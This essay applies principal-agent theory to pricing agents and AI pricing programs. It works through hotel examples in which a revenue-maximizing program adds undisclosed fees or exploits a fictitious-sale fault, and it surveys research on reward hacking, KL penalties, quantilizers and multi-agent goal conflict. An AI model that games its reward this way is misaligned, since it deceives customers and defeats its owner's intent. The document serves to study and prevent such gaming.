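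For the same expected bill, the uplift contract pays the supplier almost 17 times as much for an extra dollar of revenue as the plain share does. In the 1991 model, α is 0.2 instead of 0.012. This gives the supplier a far stronger reason to add the surprise charge. Suppliers can still present the contract as the fairest arrangement, since the owner pays only for improvement. The supplier's income also depends more on luck. The trade fair nearly doubles it, although the software had nothing to do with the fair.

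No contract in the table pays the supplier for answering a complaint or describing a fee accurately. Paying per booking at least removes the direct reward for surprise charges. But it gives the supplier a reason to fill rooms at almost any price, so the owner would need to set a minimum rate.

The forms of pay also differ in what the two sides can argue about. A flat fee doesn't require counting anything. Under a share of revenue, the owner can check the figure against her own booking system if the contract specifies how to treat cancellations, refunds and taxes. A price per result depends on what counts as a result and who keeps the log. If an AI agent earns a fee for each complaint it closes, a guest who gives up in frustration may count as a success.

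Uplift is the hardest to verify because nobody can observe what the hotel would have earned without the software. If the baseline is last year's revenue, the supplier gets credit for good weather and the trade fair. Revenue at similar hotels nearby is a better baseline, but the supplier may be the only one with that data, in which case the owner can't check the calculation.

She could instead have the software switched on in randomly chosen weeks and off in the rest. Both sides could verify that comparison, and it would remove most of the effect of luck. It would still miss damage to goodwill. A guest who feels cheated while the software is on may stay away whether it is on or off, so revenue falls in both kinds of week and the measured uplift stays the same.

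The owner also has to decide how long the baseline lasts. If better forecasts add $50,000 in revenue every year, a supplier paid 20% of uplift earns an extra $10,000 a year against a fixed baseline. If the owner resets the baseline to the previous year's revenue each January, the supplier earns the $10,000 only once and has less reason to make lasting improvements. A supplier whose charges drive guests away one year also benefits from the reset, because it starts the next year with a lower baseline.

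### When a flat fee still rewards revenue

A supplier paid a flat subscription, which resembles the fixed fee of Proposition 1, still has a reason to raise revenue. It wants the owner to renew, and she will probably decide by looking at the revenue chart. Suppose each additional $50,000 on the chart raises the chance of renewal by five percentage points, and a renewal is worth $24,000 to the supplier. Then each additional $50,000 of revenue is worth $1,200 to the supplier, equivalent to a 2.4% commission, or twice the explicit share in the table.

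The owner can weaken this hidden commission by changing what she considers when deciding whether to renew. Before the contract starts, she might tell the supplier that she will also consider her test bookings and the share of guests who return.

A flat fee for the supplier also doesn't change the pricing program. The contract governs the supplier's staff, who may still sell the owner software that maximizes revenue because most of their customers want that. In that case, cutting the supplier's commission to zero doesn't change any prices. The owner needs to ask what the program maximizes as well as what the supplier earns.

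### RealPage and the interests of tenants

Rent-setting software shows the limits of adjusting anyone's pay. RealPage sells revenue-management software that recommends rents to the landlords and managers of apartment buildings. In August 2024, the U.S. Department of Justice and eight states sued the company under antitrust law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and leases, which the software used to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied breaking the law.

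In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement with RealPage. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement does not establish that the allegations were true. Under its terms, the software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending rents, and such data could be used to train models only once it was at least 12 months old. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price decreases or aligned the prices of competing users, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

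The government's case didn't depend on how anyone was paid. A supplier that charges a flat fee per apartment gains nothing directly from a higher rent, while a property manager who earns a percentage of the rent collected gains a little. Under either arrangement, if the allegations were right, the software gave landlords the extra revenue they wanted, so the landlord, who is the principal here, might be satisfied with the result.

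The tenants bore the alleged harm, but a higher rent appears in rental income only as a gain. A tenant's loss would reduce that income only if the tenant moved out, and would reduce it less if competing buildings had raised their rents too. Multitask theory is about how a principal can protect the duties she cares about, so it offers tenants no protection from a landlord who doesn't care whether the software complies with competition law. For an owner who does care, a smaller commission is a poor substitute for refusing to share her private rates. The proposed settlement likewise restricts data and features but not the strength of pay.

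### Choosing between a fixed fee and a share

A fixed fee is easiest to defend when goodwill work competes with pricing for the agent's time, is worth a lot to the owner, and is hard for her to check. The loan officers' judgement and the factory workers' care both fit this description, and both suffered when a bonus for volume was introduced. As in Proposition 1, a fixed fee requires an agent who does decent work without a commission and divides his time as the owner asks. The owner should expect to lose some pricing effort. The evidence from the Quebec doctors suggests that the loss can be small, but the factory workers could have worked a good deal faster than they did on hourly wages.

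A small share of revenue makes sense when the owner can inspect part of the unmeasured work and wants more effort on pricing than a fixed fee gets her. The rate should stay the same however much the agent sells, and it should apply only to room income after refunds. She should judge its size by what the agent gains from one more dollar of revenue, since the total bill can be modest even when the agent receives 20% of the uplift.

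If the owner can only guess at the best commission rate, she should guess low. With the kind of cost function used for the hotel earlier, half the best rate still achieves three-quarters of the possible gain over a fixed fee. Twice the best rate achieves no gain, and three times the best rate leaves her worse off than a fixed fee by three times the possible gain.

A large share is defensible when the agent has few other duties to neglect. This might be true of a firm that only sets room rates, within limits, for an owner who sets the fees and handles complaints herself. She should deduct the cost of servicing each room before calculating the share, and the firm should be large enough to absorb the loss from a bad season. The contract should also forbid the firm to use other hotels' private rates, because a larger share makes doing so more profitable.

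## Weakening a revenue objective inside an algorithm

An owner who has chosen a small commission for her contractor can't weaken a pricing program's objective in the same way, because a program that maximizes only revenue chooses the same prices when its reward is multiplied by any positive number. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) treats rewards as arrows and compares their directions. Two rewards rank all policies, or rules for choosing actions, in the same order exactly when the angle between them is zero, and scaling down a reward doesn't change its direction.

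A smaller reward can still slow the program's learning, because many training methods take smaller steps when the reward is smaller. But the program will still move toward the same prices. To weaken the revenue objective, the designer has to give the program another goal that competes with revenue.

### A penalty for leaving the usual prices

One counterweight is a penalty for departing from a reference policy, the pricing behaviour the program starts from. For the hotel, this could be the owner's own pricing over the past few years. Let π₀(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action a, π(a) the probability that the program takes it, and R(a) the revenue it brings in. The program maximizes

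Σ π(a)R(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The designer chooses β, the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers commonly use a KL penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on a reward learned from people's judgements (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024, *Catastrophic Goodhart*).

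Raising π(a) slightly changes the objective by R(a) − β log(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β per unit of probability. At the best policy, this amount is the same for every action the program uses, since otherwise it could gain by moving probability from one action to another. So log(π(a)/π₀(a)) equals R(a)/β plus a constant, which gives

π(a) ∝ π₀(a)·exp(R(a)/β)

with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Revenue now appears only in the ratio R/β, so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling β. The counterpart of a contractor's commission α is therefore 1/β.

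Suppose the hotel's program has three choices each night, with invented revenue and value in hundreds of dollars.

| Action | Reference probability | Revenue | Owner's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual rate | 0.69 | 10 | 10 |
| Better-timed rate | 0.30 | 12 | 12 |
| Rate with an undisclosed fee | 0.01 | 13 | 0 |

At β = 0.5, the three weights, measured relative to the usual rate, are 0.69, 0.30·e⁴ = 16.4 and 0.01·e⁶ = 4.0. They add up to 21.1, so the program charges the undisclosed fee on 4.0/21.1 = 19% of nights. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

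| β | Usual rate | Better-timed rate | Undisclosed fee | Expected revenue | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 69% | 30% | 1% | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 | 36% | 60% | 4% | 11.3 | 10.8 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 78% | 19% | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| 0.2 | 0% | 17% | 83% | 12.8 | 2.0 |

As β decreases, value rises and then falls, as it does in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Value peaks near β = 1.3, and below about 0.7 the owner would have been better off leaving her prices alone. Revenue rises all the way down the table, so an owner who adjusts β by watching revenue will keep lowering β.

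The penalty also reduces her honest revenue. Charging the better-timed rate every night would earn 12, but at β = 1.5 the program earns 11.3. To make the program choose the better-timed rate 19 times as often as the usual one, she has to lower β to about 0.53, and the program then adds the undisclosed fee on 17% of nights.

Two recent papers describe the same drawback in language model training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) examines a model that starts out twice as likely to give a second-best response as the best one, and proves that it can stay accurate only if the penalty is weak. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also argues that the KL penalty limits what a model can learn. It proposes steering training towards policies where small changes hardly affect the reward, because the reward should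 be more accurate there.

### The usual prices have to be acceptable

These results all depend on the reference policy. Suppose the hotel had been adding the undisclosed fee on 10% of nights and charging the usual rate on 60%. The owner's value would start at 9.6 and fall to 7.9 at β = 1.5. At every finite β, she would do worse than if she left the reference policy in place.

If the past prices never included the fee, the program would never charge it, however small β became, because zero times any number is zero. It would also never try a good price the hotel hadn't used before. An owner with a few bad months in her records may therefore gain more by deleting those months before training than by adjusting β.

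*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this dependence into its definition of reward hacking. A proxy such as revenue is an acceptable starting point if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy. In the hotel example, r is 0.44, and the program hacks its reward at β = 0.5 but not at β = 1.5. With the fee on 10% of nights, r is −0.38, so revenue is no longer an acceptable proxy.

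A past correlation between revenue and true reward helps to decide how far a program may depart from past prices, although it is poor grounds for paying an agent on revenue. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward, which rises with the gain in the proxy (here, revenue) and falls with the distance from the reference policy. They measure distance by the chi-squared divergence, χ² = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1, where π is the program's policy and π₀ is the reference policy. This divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the program does something that the reference policy rarely does. The program maximizes expected revenue minus λ√χ². The theorem sets λ at σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of revenue under the reference policy and r is the correlation, so a weaker correlation requires a larger penalty.

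For the hotel, λ is 0.85. The program chooses the better-timed rate on 95% of nights and the undisclosed fee on 5%, which gives a revenue of 12.0 and a value of 11.4. With a KL penalty tuned to give the same revenue, it would choose the fee on 16% of nights, and the value would be only 10.0.

To calculate r, however, the owner needs to know the true value of past nights. She could estimate it by rating a sample of them.

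### Small departures that add up

A penalty on each decision can miss harm that builds up over many decisions. In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations, a program gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin over the patient's health. The program can stay close to the reference policy at every step by giving slightly less insulin each time, yet leave the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A hotel program could similarly raise rates for regular guests a little each week until few of them still book.

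Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also penalize changes in how often the program reaches each situation. In the insulin simulation, where scores closer to zero are better, the reference policy scored −72,600 on true reward and a program without a penalty scored −599,000. A KL penalty on individual decisions gave −73,400, no improvement on the reference policy, while a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together gave −47,600. Training on the true reward gave −43,400.

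These scores come from the best penalty strength for each method. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength by looking at the true reward, which a real designer doesn't have. Liu, Sun and Zheng's method assumes a value of r and trains the program against the worst true reward consistent with that value. In tests based on the same simulations, their method did better than the earlier one in the worst case and remained competitive on the actual true reward.

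But Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose r either. They tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for insulin. They also found that programs trained with the earlier method still reached situations that the reference policy never reached, although in theory the penalty there should be enormous. This happened because the network that estimates the distance was undertrained. An owner whose supplier promises such a penalty could ask how the supplier checks that estimate.

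### Rare actions with enormous rewards

Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty can fail completely when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are relatively common. Some policies then earn arbitrarily high reward and barely differ from the reference policy, but are no more valuable than it.

Suppose a fault in the booking system lets the program record a fictitious sale of $100 million, and the reference policy triggers it on one night in a trillion. A program that triggers it on one night in a thousand raises average recorded revenue by $100,000 a night. The KL divergence rises by only about 0.02, because the program behaves normally on the other 999 nights. With β = 1.5, which is equivalent to $150 in this example, the penalty is about $3 a night.

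Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty can raise value without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and value itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. The hotel example shows why independence matters. Revenue there never exceeds 13, so there are no extreme errors, yet value still collapses as β falls. The undisclosed fee both inflates revenue and destroys value, so the error is not independent of value. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that independence does not seem to hold in practice. They found mostly light tails in two reward models for language, but a revenue figure that software can alter might behave differently.

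### Revenue targets

The designer can rule out enormous rewards by capping the revenue that counts each night. The cap then acts as a target, and revenue above it adds nothing to the program's reward.

With a target of 12, the better-timed rate and the undisclosed fee earn the same reward, so the program could choose either. If the designer adds a very weak KL penalty to break the tie, the program uses the two in the reference proportions of 30 to 1, charging the fee on about 3% of nights. The owner's value is then 11.6, higher than with any of the penalties above.

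This result depends on knowing how much honest pricing can earn. If the target were 12.5, the same program could reach it only by charging the fee, and would do so almost every night.

A single target also fits few nights. On the night of a concert, when an honest rate might bring in 20, a target of 12 loses as much as 8. On a wet Tuesday, when honest pricing can earn only 8 and a fee would raise that to 9, the target doesn't restrain the program. The owner could tie the target to a forecast of demand, as long as the program that sets prices doesn't also make the forecast.

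She should apply the cap to each night's revenue, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues show that capping the average can worsen the problem with heavy tails. One fictitious sale could meet the whole target, and the program would then do best by following the reference policy on every other night, without improving any prices.

### Random choice among good prices

Quantilization replaces a fixed target with a share of past behaviour. The designer ranks the reference policy's actions by revenue, and the program picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the reference policy takes each action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the method for agents whose goals leave out things that people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether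 it causes a crash.

| q | Usual rate | Better-timed rate | Undisclosed fee | Expected revenue | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 30% | 1% | 10.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 60% | 2% | 11.3 | 11.0 |
| 0.31 | 0% | 97% | 3% | 12.0 | 11.6 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 12.1 | 10.8 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 13.0 | 0 |

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy, so average hidden harm can't grow by more than that factor. The undisclosed fee overstates value by 13 on 1% of nights, an average of 0.13. At q = 0.1 the average overstatement can be at most 1.3, which is the gap between revenue and value in the table. The owner can calculate this limit without knowing which action causes the harm, provided she can bound the average harm from her past prices.

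*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this guarantee also requires a limit on how far the measure can understate value. A hotel can easily violate that condition. Suppose the owner's low winter rates bring in little money but win guests who return for years, and this hidden benefit offsets the harm from a few expensive nights with surprise charges. Her past pricing looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer that selects high-revenue nights drops the winter rates and keeps the surprise charges.

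Carey tested quantilizers on three computer games, using human play as the reference. In all three games, the quantilizers beat programs that maximized the flawed score. Compared with programs that imitated the human players, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better in a game about a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. If a hotel's past pricing is decent, copying it may be competitive with any of these methods.

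Repetition weakens the guarantee, because a hotel sets prices every night and harm can depend on several nights together. Suppose a newspaper runs a story only if the hotel adds the undisclosed fee three nights in a row. At the reference rate of 1%, the chance of this on any three nights is one in a million. At q = 0.1 it is one in a thousand, so the risk is 1,000 times higher instead of 10. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, gives a similar warning about daily stock trading. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to linked decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the policy, but the designer then needs a model of how one night's price affects later nights.

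### Stopping the training early

The designer can also stop training partway, because a program that starts from the usual prices passes through milder policies as it moves toward the one that maximizes revenue. One simple training rule multiplies each action's probability by exp(0.1·R(a)) in every round and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t rounds, the policy is the same as the penalized policy with β = 10/t.

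The hotel's program therefore serves the owner best after about 8 rounds. After 14 rounds her value is roughly back where it started, and after 50 it is 2.0. With this rule, halving the reward doubles the number of rounds the program needs to reach the same policy, so shrinking the reward does affect the result if the number of rounds is fixed.

Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop training. Training tends to find the most efficient improvements first, so each further change in behaviour raises the proxy by less. The designer states the largest angle she thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. The rule stops training when the proxy's next gain is so small, relative to the change in behaviour, that some true reward within that angle of the proxy could fall.

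In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments with small simulated worlds, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of the world. If the designer underestimates the angle, the program can in the worst case do as much damage as it would without the rule.

In the other four-fifths of cases there was no such fall to prevent, so an owner shouldn't assume that every imperfect measure needs weakening. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) supports this caution by proving that reward errors that change the ranking of policies can be harmless or even helpful during training, and that errors that preserve the ranking can slow training down. An owner has better reason to give up revenue if her list of possible actions includes one, like the undisclosed fee,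 that earns more but harms her. If she can remove that action from the program's choices, she may not need to weaken the objective.

### The wording of an instruction

An owner who uses a language model usually has no β to set. She writes an instruction, and the strength of the revenue objective depends partly on how she words it. "Maximize revenue" is presumably stronger than "try to improve revenue", but neither phrase contains a number that she could reduce by 20%. Telling the model to count revenue half as much as goodwill doesn't solve this, because the model has no unit in which to compare the two.

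The same words may also have different effects in different prompts. "Try to improve revenue" may dominate a prompt that otherwise contains only a table of past revenue, but matter much less in one with two paragraphs on how to treat guests. Small differences in phrasing can have large effects, and an owner can calibrate the wording only by watching what prices and fees the model proposes. She may have to start again when the supplier replaces the model.

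The owner doesn't know the reference policy either. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's example of an implied term, a worker hired to carry boxes walks around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. A language model has learned from a lot of human writing and may well supply some implied terms, such as honest descriptions of fees. But the owner can't look up which terms it will supply, or how strongly worded a revenue goal must be to override them.

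If the model's developers used a KL penalty, the penalty limited how far training moved the model from an earlier version. It does not hold the model to the hotel's usual prices when a later prompt includes an instruction about revenue.

The owner can regain a numerical setting for the strength of the revenue objective by moving that objective out of the prompt. She asks the model for ten separate proposals for tonight's rate and fees, with a prompt that describes honest pricing and doesn't mention revenue. A simple program then forecasts the revenue from each proposal and picks the highest. This approximates a quantilizer with q = 0.1, and asking for fewer proposals weakens the objective. With the probabilities in the hotel example, the best of ten proposals would include the undisclosed fee on just under 10% of nights and give a value of 10.8. The method still requires the model's ordinary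 proposals to be acceptable, so the owner should read a few dozen of them before she lets the program choose.

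## Splitting duties between agents and limiting what each may do

So far, the agent who sets the hotel's prices has also had duties that revenue doesn't measure. The owner could protect those duties only by weakening his reward or changing the measure. She may be able to keep a strong reward for pricing by giving the other duties to someone else, or by taking away the decisions through which the price setter does harm. Holmstrom and Milgrom examined both options in their 1991 paper.

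### One agent for each duty

In their model of job design, the owner divides many small duties between two identical agents. Each duty has its own performance measure with independent noise. An agent's private cost depends only on how much he works in total, so his duties are perfect substitutes.

According to Proposition 5, the owner should never make both agents' pay depend on the same duty. Suppose two revenue managers each split their time equally between weekday and weekend rates and earn a 5% commission on both kinds of revenue. If luck typically moves each kind of revenue by $200,000 a year, it moves each commission by $10,000. With a risk aversion of r = 0.0001 per dollar, a manager wants a premium of $5,000 to bear the risk in each commission, which makes $20,000 for all four commissions.

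If one manager instead takes all the weekday rates and the other all the weekend rates, both work as much as before, so 5% is still enough to motivate them, and each kind of rate gets the same total attention. But only two commissions remain, and the risk premium falls to $10,000. The proof uses the same reassignment for any set of shared duties.

The saving arises because the risk premium depends on the commission rate, not on how much of the work the manager does. At a given commission rate, a manager who spends an hour a week on weekend rates bears as much risk from them as one who spends all week on them. The proof does not rely on the usual concern that each agent will leave shared work to the other. Large software vendors and programs have little or no aversion to risk, so an owner who uses two of either saves little or nothing this way.

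### Sorting duties by how well she can measure them

Propositions 6 and 7 concern which duties to assign to the same agent. An agent whose duties are perfect substitutes drops any duty that pays less per hour than the rest. The owner must therefore reward the agent's attention to every duty at the same hourly rate, which must be high enough to compensate him for his last hour of work and so must rise with his workload.

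A high rate is expensive when the measure is noisy, so under Proposition 6 the owner gives the hardest-to-measure duties to the agent with the lighter workload and the lower rate. The owner ranks the duties by how much noise each adds per unit of attention it needs.

Proposition 7 adds that the workloads should differ even though the agents are identical. If the workloads are equal, both agents need the same rate, so the owner can give one agent all the noisy duties at no extra cost. If she then shifts a little work from him to the other agent, the total cost of effort hardly changes, since the last hour is equally burdensome to both. But the rate falls on the noisy duties and rises on the accurately measured ones, which lowers the total risk premium.

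In an invented example, ten duties each need one unit of attention. An agent with t duties has a cost of ½t², so he needs a rate of t. Noise multiplied by risk aversion is 0.5 for each of the five duties that are hard to measure and 0.1 for each of the five that are easy to measure.

| Division of the ten duties | Effort cost | Risk premium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five each, in any mixture | 25 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
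| Four hard-to-measure duties; the other six | 26 | 34 | 60 |
| Four easy-to-measure duties; the other six | 26 | 50 | 76 |

The best division saves only 4% compared with an equal one, while giving the light job the easy duties costs far more than either.

Every duty in this example can be measured in some way. If one could not, the agent responsible for it would need a fixed wage, and by the logic of Proposition 1, a commission on any of his other duties would draw him away from it. Separating the duties would then matter much more, because without separation the owner could not pay a commission even for the measured ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest, for example, that different teachers could teach basic skills and higher-level thinking at different times of the day.

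### A forecaster and a guest manager

For the hotel, the theory suggests splitting the work into two jobs. A forecaster predicts demand and proposes room rates, and earns a large share of room income minus the cost of servicing the rooms. A guest manager sets fees, decides on refunds and answers complaints for a fixed salary. Only the guest manager can add a charge at the last step of a booking, and gains nothing by doing so.

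But guests also care about the room rate. Suppose again that the hotel sells 100 − P rooms a night at a price of P dollars and that each occupied room costs $20 to service. Suppose also that each dollar it charges above $40 costs it 50 cents per guest in future bookings.

| Price | Tonight's profit | Future bookings lost | Owner's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $1,200 | $0 | $1,200 |
| $50 | $1,500 | $250 | $1,250 |
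| $60 | $1,600 | $400 | $1,200 |

The forecaster charges $60, although the owner would prefer $50. The guest manager can describe every fee accurately and still lose guests because of the rate. The model leaves this out because it assumes that each agent affects a duty's measure only through the attention he gives to that duty. Letting the guest manager veto rates wouldn't solve the problem. An agent on a fixed salary has no reason to care about empty rooms and could avoid complaints by vetoing every high rate. The alternative is to keep the duties together and make the price setter bear the consequences.

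Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can group duties, since a worker's output and its quality can't always be separated. When duties are large and differ in size, the need to keep workloads even may also reverse some of their conclusions.

The assumption of independent noise also matters. If luck moves two measures together, giving the duties to different agents spreads the risk and lets the owner compare the agents. For instance, if weekday and weekend revenue both jump in May, she can credit the trade fair next door instead of either manager. But grouping duties by measurability would put weekday and weekend rates in one job, so the two considerations can conflict, and the paper offers no rule for combining them.

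Finally, the model excludes duties that make each other easier. If reading guest reviews helps with both pricing and goodwill, for example, splitting the duties means both agents must read them or one must go without. Sharing can also be better when the duties are merely imperfect substitutes. With the cost function from the first numerical hotel example, an agent gladly does two units each of pricing and goodwill work, but only three units if he has a single duty. At p = 3, two such agents produce a joint surplus of 32 if they share both duties on fixed fees, but only 25 if one specialises in pricing on the best commission and the other in goodwill on a fixed fee.

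### Loan officers as hunters and farmers

*A Structural Model of a Multitasking Salesforce* (Kim, Sudhir and Uetake, 2022) examines specialization where the work of one job affects the results of the other. It uses data from a microfinance bank whose loan officers both find borrowers and collect repayments, with pay that depends on both. Kim, Sudhir and Uetake fitted a model of the officers' choices to these data, so they could simulate job designs and pay formulas that the bank hadn't tried.

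The model has two types of officer. "Hunters" are better at acquiring loans and "farmers" are better at collecting them. Kim and colleagues found that having hunters only acquire loans and farmers only collect them would hurt the bank, although these differences seem to make specialization even more attractive than in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where the agents are identical.

The reason is that officers know things about customers that the bank doesn't. Farmers use this knowledge to collect loans better, which helps the bank, but hunters use it in ways that bring in worse borrowers (adverse selection). Under specialization, the harm from adverse selection outweighs the gain in efficiency. A hotel forecaster would create the same problem by filling rooms with guests likely to cause trouble for the guest manager.

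The formula for combining the two measures also mattered. Suppose one officer scores 8 on acquisition and 2 on repayment, while another scores 5 on both. Adding the scores gives each officer 10, but multiplying gives 16 and 25, so a multiplicative bonus discourages an officer from concentrating on one duty. In the simulations, it reduced the hunters' harmful specialization but lowered the farmers' performance.

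These are predictions from a fitted model, not results from a bank that reorganized its staff. The bank also measured both duties, so the study doesn't test the advice to separate measured duties from unmeasured ones. It does show that an owner should first ask whether one agent's choices determine how hard the other's job is.

### Limits as a substitute for pay

Limiting what an agent may do can protect a duty without adding a second agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider activities that benefit only the agent, such as making personal calls at work or pricing rooms for another hotel on the side. They assume an employer can ban an activity but can't monitor how much time the agent spends on it. A ban on personal calls, for example, is easier to enforce than a rule limiting them to 2% of working hours. But a ban also costs the employer money, because an agent who loses something he values wants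 more pay.

Let α be what the agent expects to earn from an extra hour of pricing work. He spends time on a private activity until another hour of it is worth only α to him. In this model, his total hours don't depend on which activities the owner allows, so every private hour replaces an hour of pricing. The owner should allow an activity if its total value to him exceeds what the same hours of pricing would be worth to her.

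Suppose an hour of pricing is worth $50 to the owner. In a month, t hours of personal calls are worth 90t − 10t² dollars to the agent, and t hours of work for another hotel are worth 70t − t².

| α | Private activity | Hours a month | Value to the agent | Value of those hours in pricing | Owner's best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Personal calls | 4.5 | $202.50 | $225 | Ban |
| $0 | Another hotel | 35 | $1,225 | $1,750 | Ban |
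| $20 | Personal calls | 3.5 | $192.50 | $175 | Allow |
| $20 | Another hotel | 25 | $1,125 | $1,250 | Ban |
| $40 | Personal calls | 2.5 | $162.50 | $125 | Allow |
| $40 | Another hotel | 15 | $825 | $750 | Allow |

By Proposition 3, an agent with a stronger reward should have more freedom. The potential value of an activity is a poor guide to whether the owner should ban it. Ten hours a month of side work for the other hotel would create a net gain of $100, while personal calls can never create more than $40. Yet at α = $20 the owner allows the calls and bans the side job, because the agent would spend 25 hours on it instead of ten.

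Proposition 4 gives the best reward when the owner also chooses the limits. If p is the value of an hour of pricing, then

α = p / (1 + rσ²/(dt/dα))

where dt/dα is the number of extra pricing hours she gets by raising α by one dollar. Suppose the agent's marginal cost rises by $10 with each extra hour he works in the month. A dollar more then adds 0.1 hours to his total, moves 0.05 hours from personal calls and moves 0.5 hours from the other hotel, so dt/dα is 0.65 when she allows both. With rσ² = 0.15, she does best to allow both activities and set α at about $41. If rσ² rises to 0.6, she should ban both, which leaves dt/dα at 0.1, and set α at about $7.

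When performance is harder to measure, employers should use weaker rewards and more restrictions. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that bureaucracies may have rigid rules for this reason. They use the same reasoning to explain Anderson and Schmittlein's finding that electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff instead of independent representatives where individual sales were hard to measure. A firm may find it easier to stop its own staff than independent representatives from selling other manufacturers' products.

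### Which prices and fees the agent may touch

The firm that supplies a pricing program may have a side business, such as steering guests to its own booking site. Propositions 3 and 4 apply fairly directly to such activities, and they suggest tighter restrictions on a vendor with a flat fee than on one with a large share of room income.

Unlike a private activity, a surprise fee raises the measure that determines the agent's pay. A stronger reward therefore makes him spend less time on personal calls but add more fees. The advice to give a strongly rewarded agent more freedom is wrong for fees, because keeping them out of his control becomes more important as his reward grows.

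In the earlier example with forecasting, fees and complaints, banning the agent from adding fees makes a strong reward worthwhile. The best commission rises from 0.5 to 0.9, just as it did when fee income was excluded.

Part of Proposition 3 still applies, in that the owner should decide what to allow based on how far the agent will take it. In the earlier fee example, a small fee benefited the owner, but a program rewarded for fee income could keep raising it until she was worse off than with no fee. If she can only allow fees or ban them, she should ban them. With software, she can also set a cap if she has some idea of how large a fee her guests will tolerate. The 1991 model leaves out this option.

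The same reasoning applies to customer groups. An agent who can vary rates by date and room type has most of what he needs for forecasting. The owner might forbid him to charge returning guests more, because that could raise revenue immediately but drive those guests away later. She could also freeze rates automatically during an evacuation order.

She may also want a minimum rate. *Price Delegation and Performance Pay* (Lo, Dessein and colleagues, 2016) studied such limits using a survey that asked 261 industrial equipment manufacturers about one salesperson each. The salespeople typically earned a share of revenue and could offer discounts up to a set percentage without asking a manager.

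Their theory explains why a firm would limit discounts but not ban them. Suppose a machine costs $40 to make and customers value it at anything up to $200. A salesperson who doesn't know a particular customer's value maximizes expected revenue by charging $100, while the firm would prefer $120. A salesperson who does know the value charges exactly that, which also suits the firm as long as the price covers the cost. A minimum price of $120 would stop an uninformed salesperson from charging too little, but would also prevent an informed one from making a profitable sale to a customer who will pay only $100. The firm should therefore give more freedom to salespeople who know their customers.

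As the theory predicts, Lo and colleagues found that higher commission rates went with substantially more pricing authority. Salespeople with longer tenure or greater ability also had more authority. The link between commissions and authority matches the direction of Proposition 3, but for a different reason, since commissions here encourage salespeople to learn what customers will pay. The data come from a single survey, so something else could drive both pay and authority. But the firms set commission rates for whole sales groups and discount limits for individuals, which makes it less likely that the limits determined the pay.

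Salespeople had less authority where industry demand fluctuated more, perhaps because the firm understood market trends better than they did. A hotel owner often knows less about the market than her pricing agent, so this finding may not apply to her. Ghosh, Lafontaine and Lo, in *Delegation and Pay-for-performance*, reported that firms gave less pricing authority where they had a greater need for internal coordination. This related result may be more useful to her, because a hotel whose room rates create work for the guest manager has such a need.

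### Dividing duties among AI agents

Splitting work usually means handing it over, which takes time. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a theory of AI and job design, shows that quicker hand-offs favour narrower jobs. If hand-offs take no time, a separate job for each task is cheapest. The theory covers production costs, not incentives, but it suggests that an owner who can pass files between copies of a language model almost instantly might split the hotel's duties more finely than she would among employees.

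A hand-off can still lose information. In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) consider systems in which a supervising AI agent assigns parts of a task to other agents and combines their answers. Each of these agents has its own instructions and tools and can read only a limited amount of text, so it may know things the supervisor doesn't. At the hotel, one agent might see that a concert has been cancelled while another reads complaints about Friday's rates, and the supervisor sees only their summaries. The supervisor could read everything itself, but this would defeat much of the purpose of delegating.

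Rauba and colleagues also argue that AI agents may develop goals that conflict with the supervisor's. An incomplete objective is enough to cause the hotel's problem, even without such goals. The researchers propose two general remedies, limiting the possible outcomes and designing incentives, but they run no experiments and give no rule for dividing duties.

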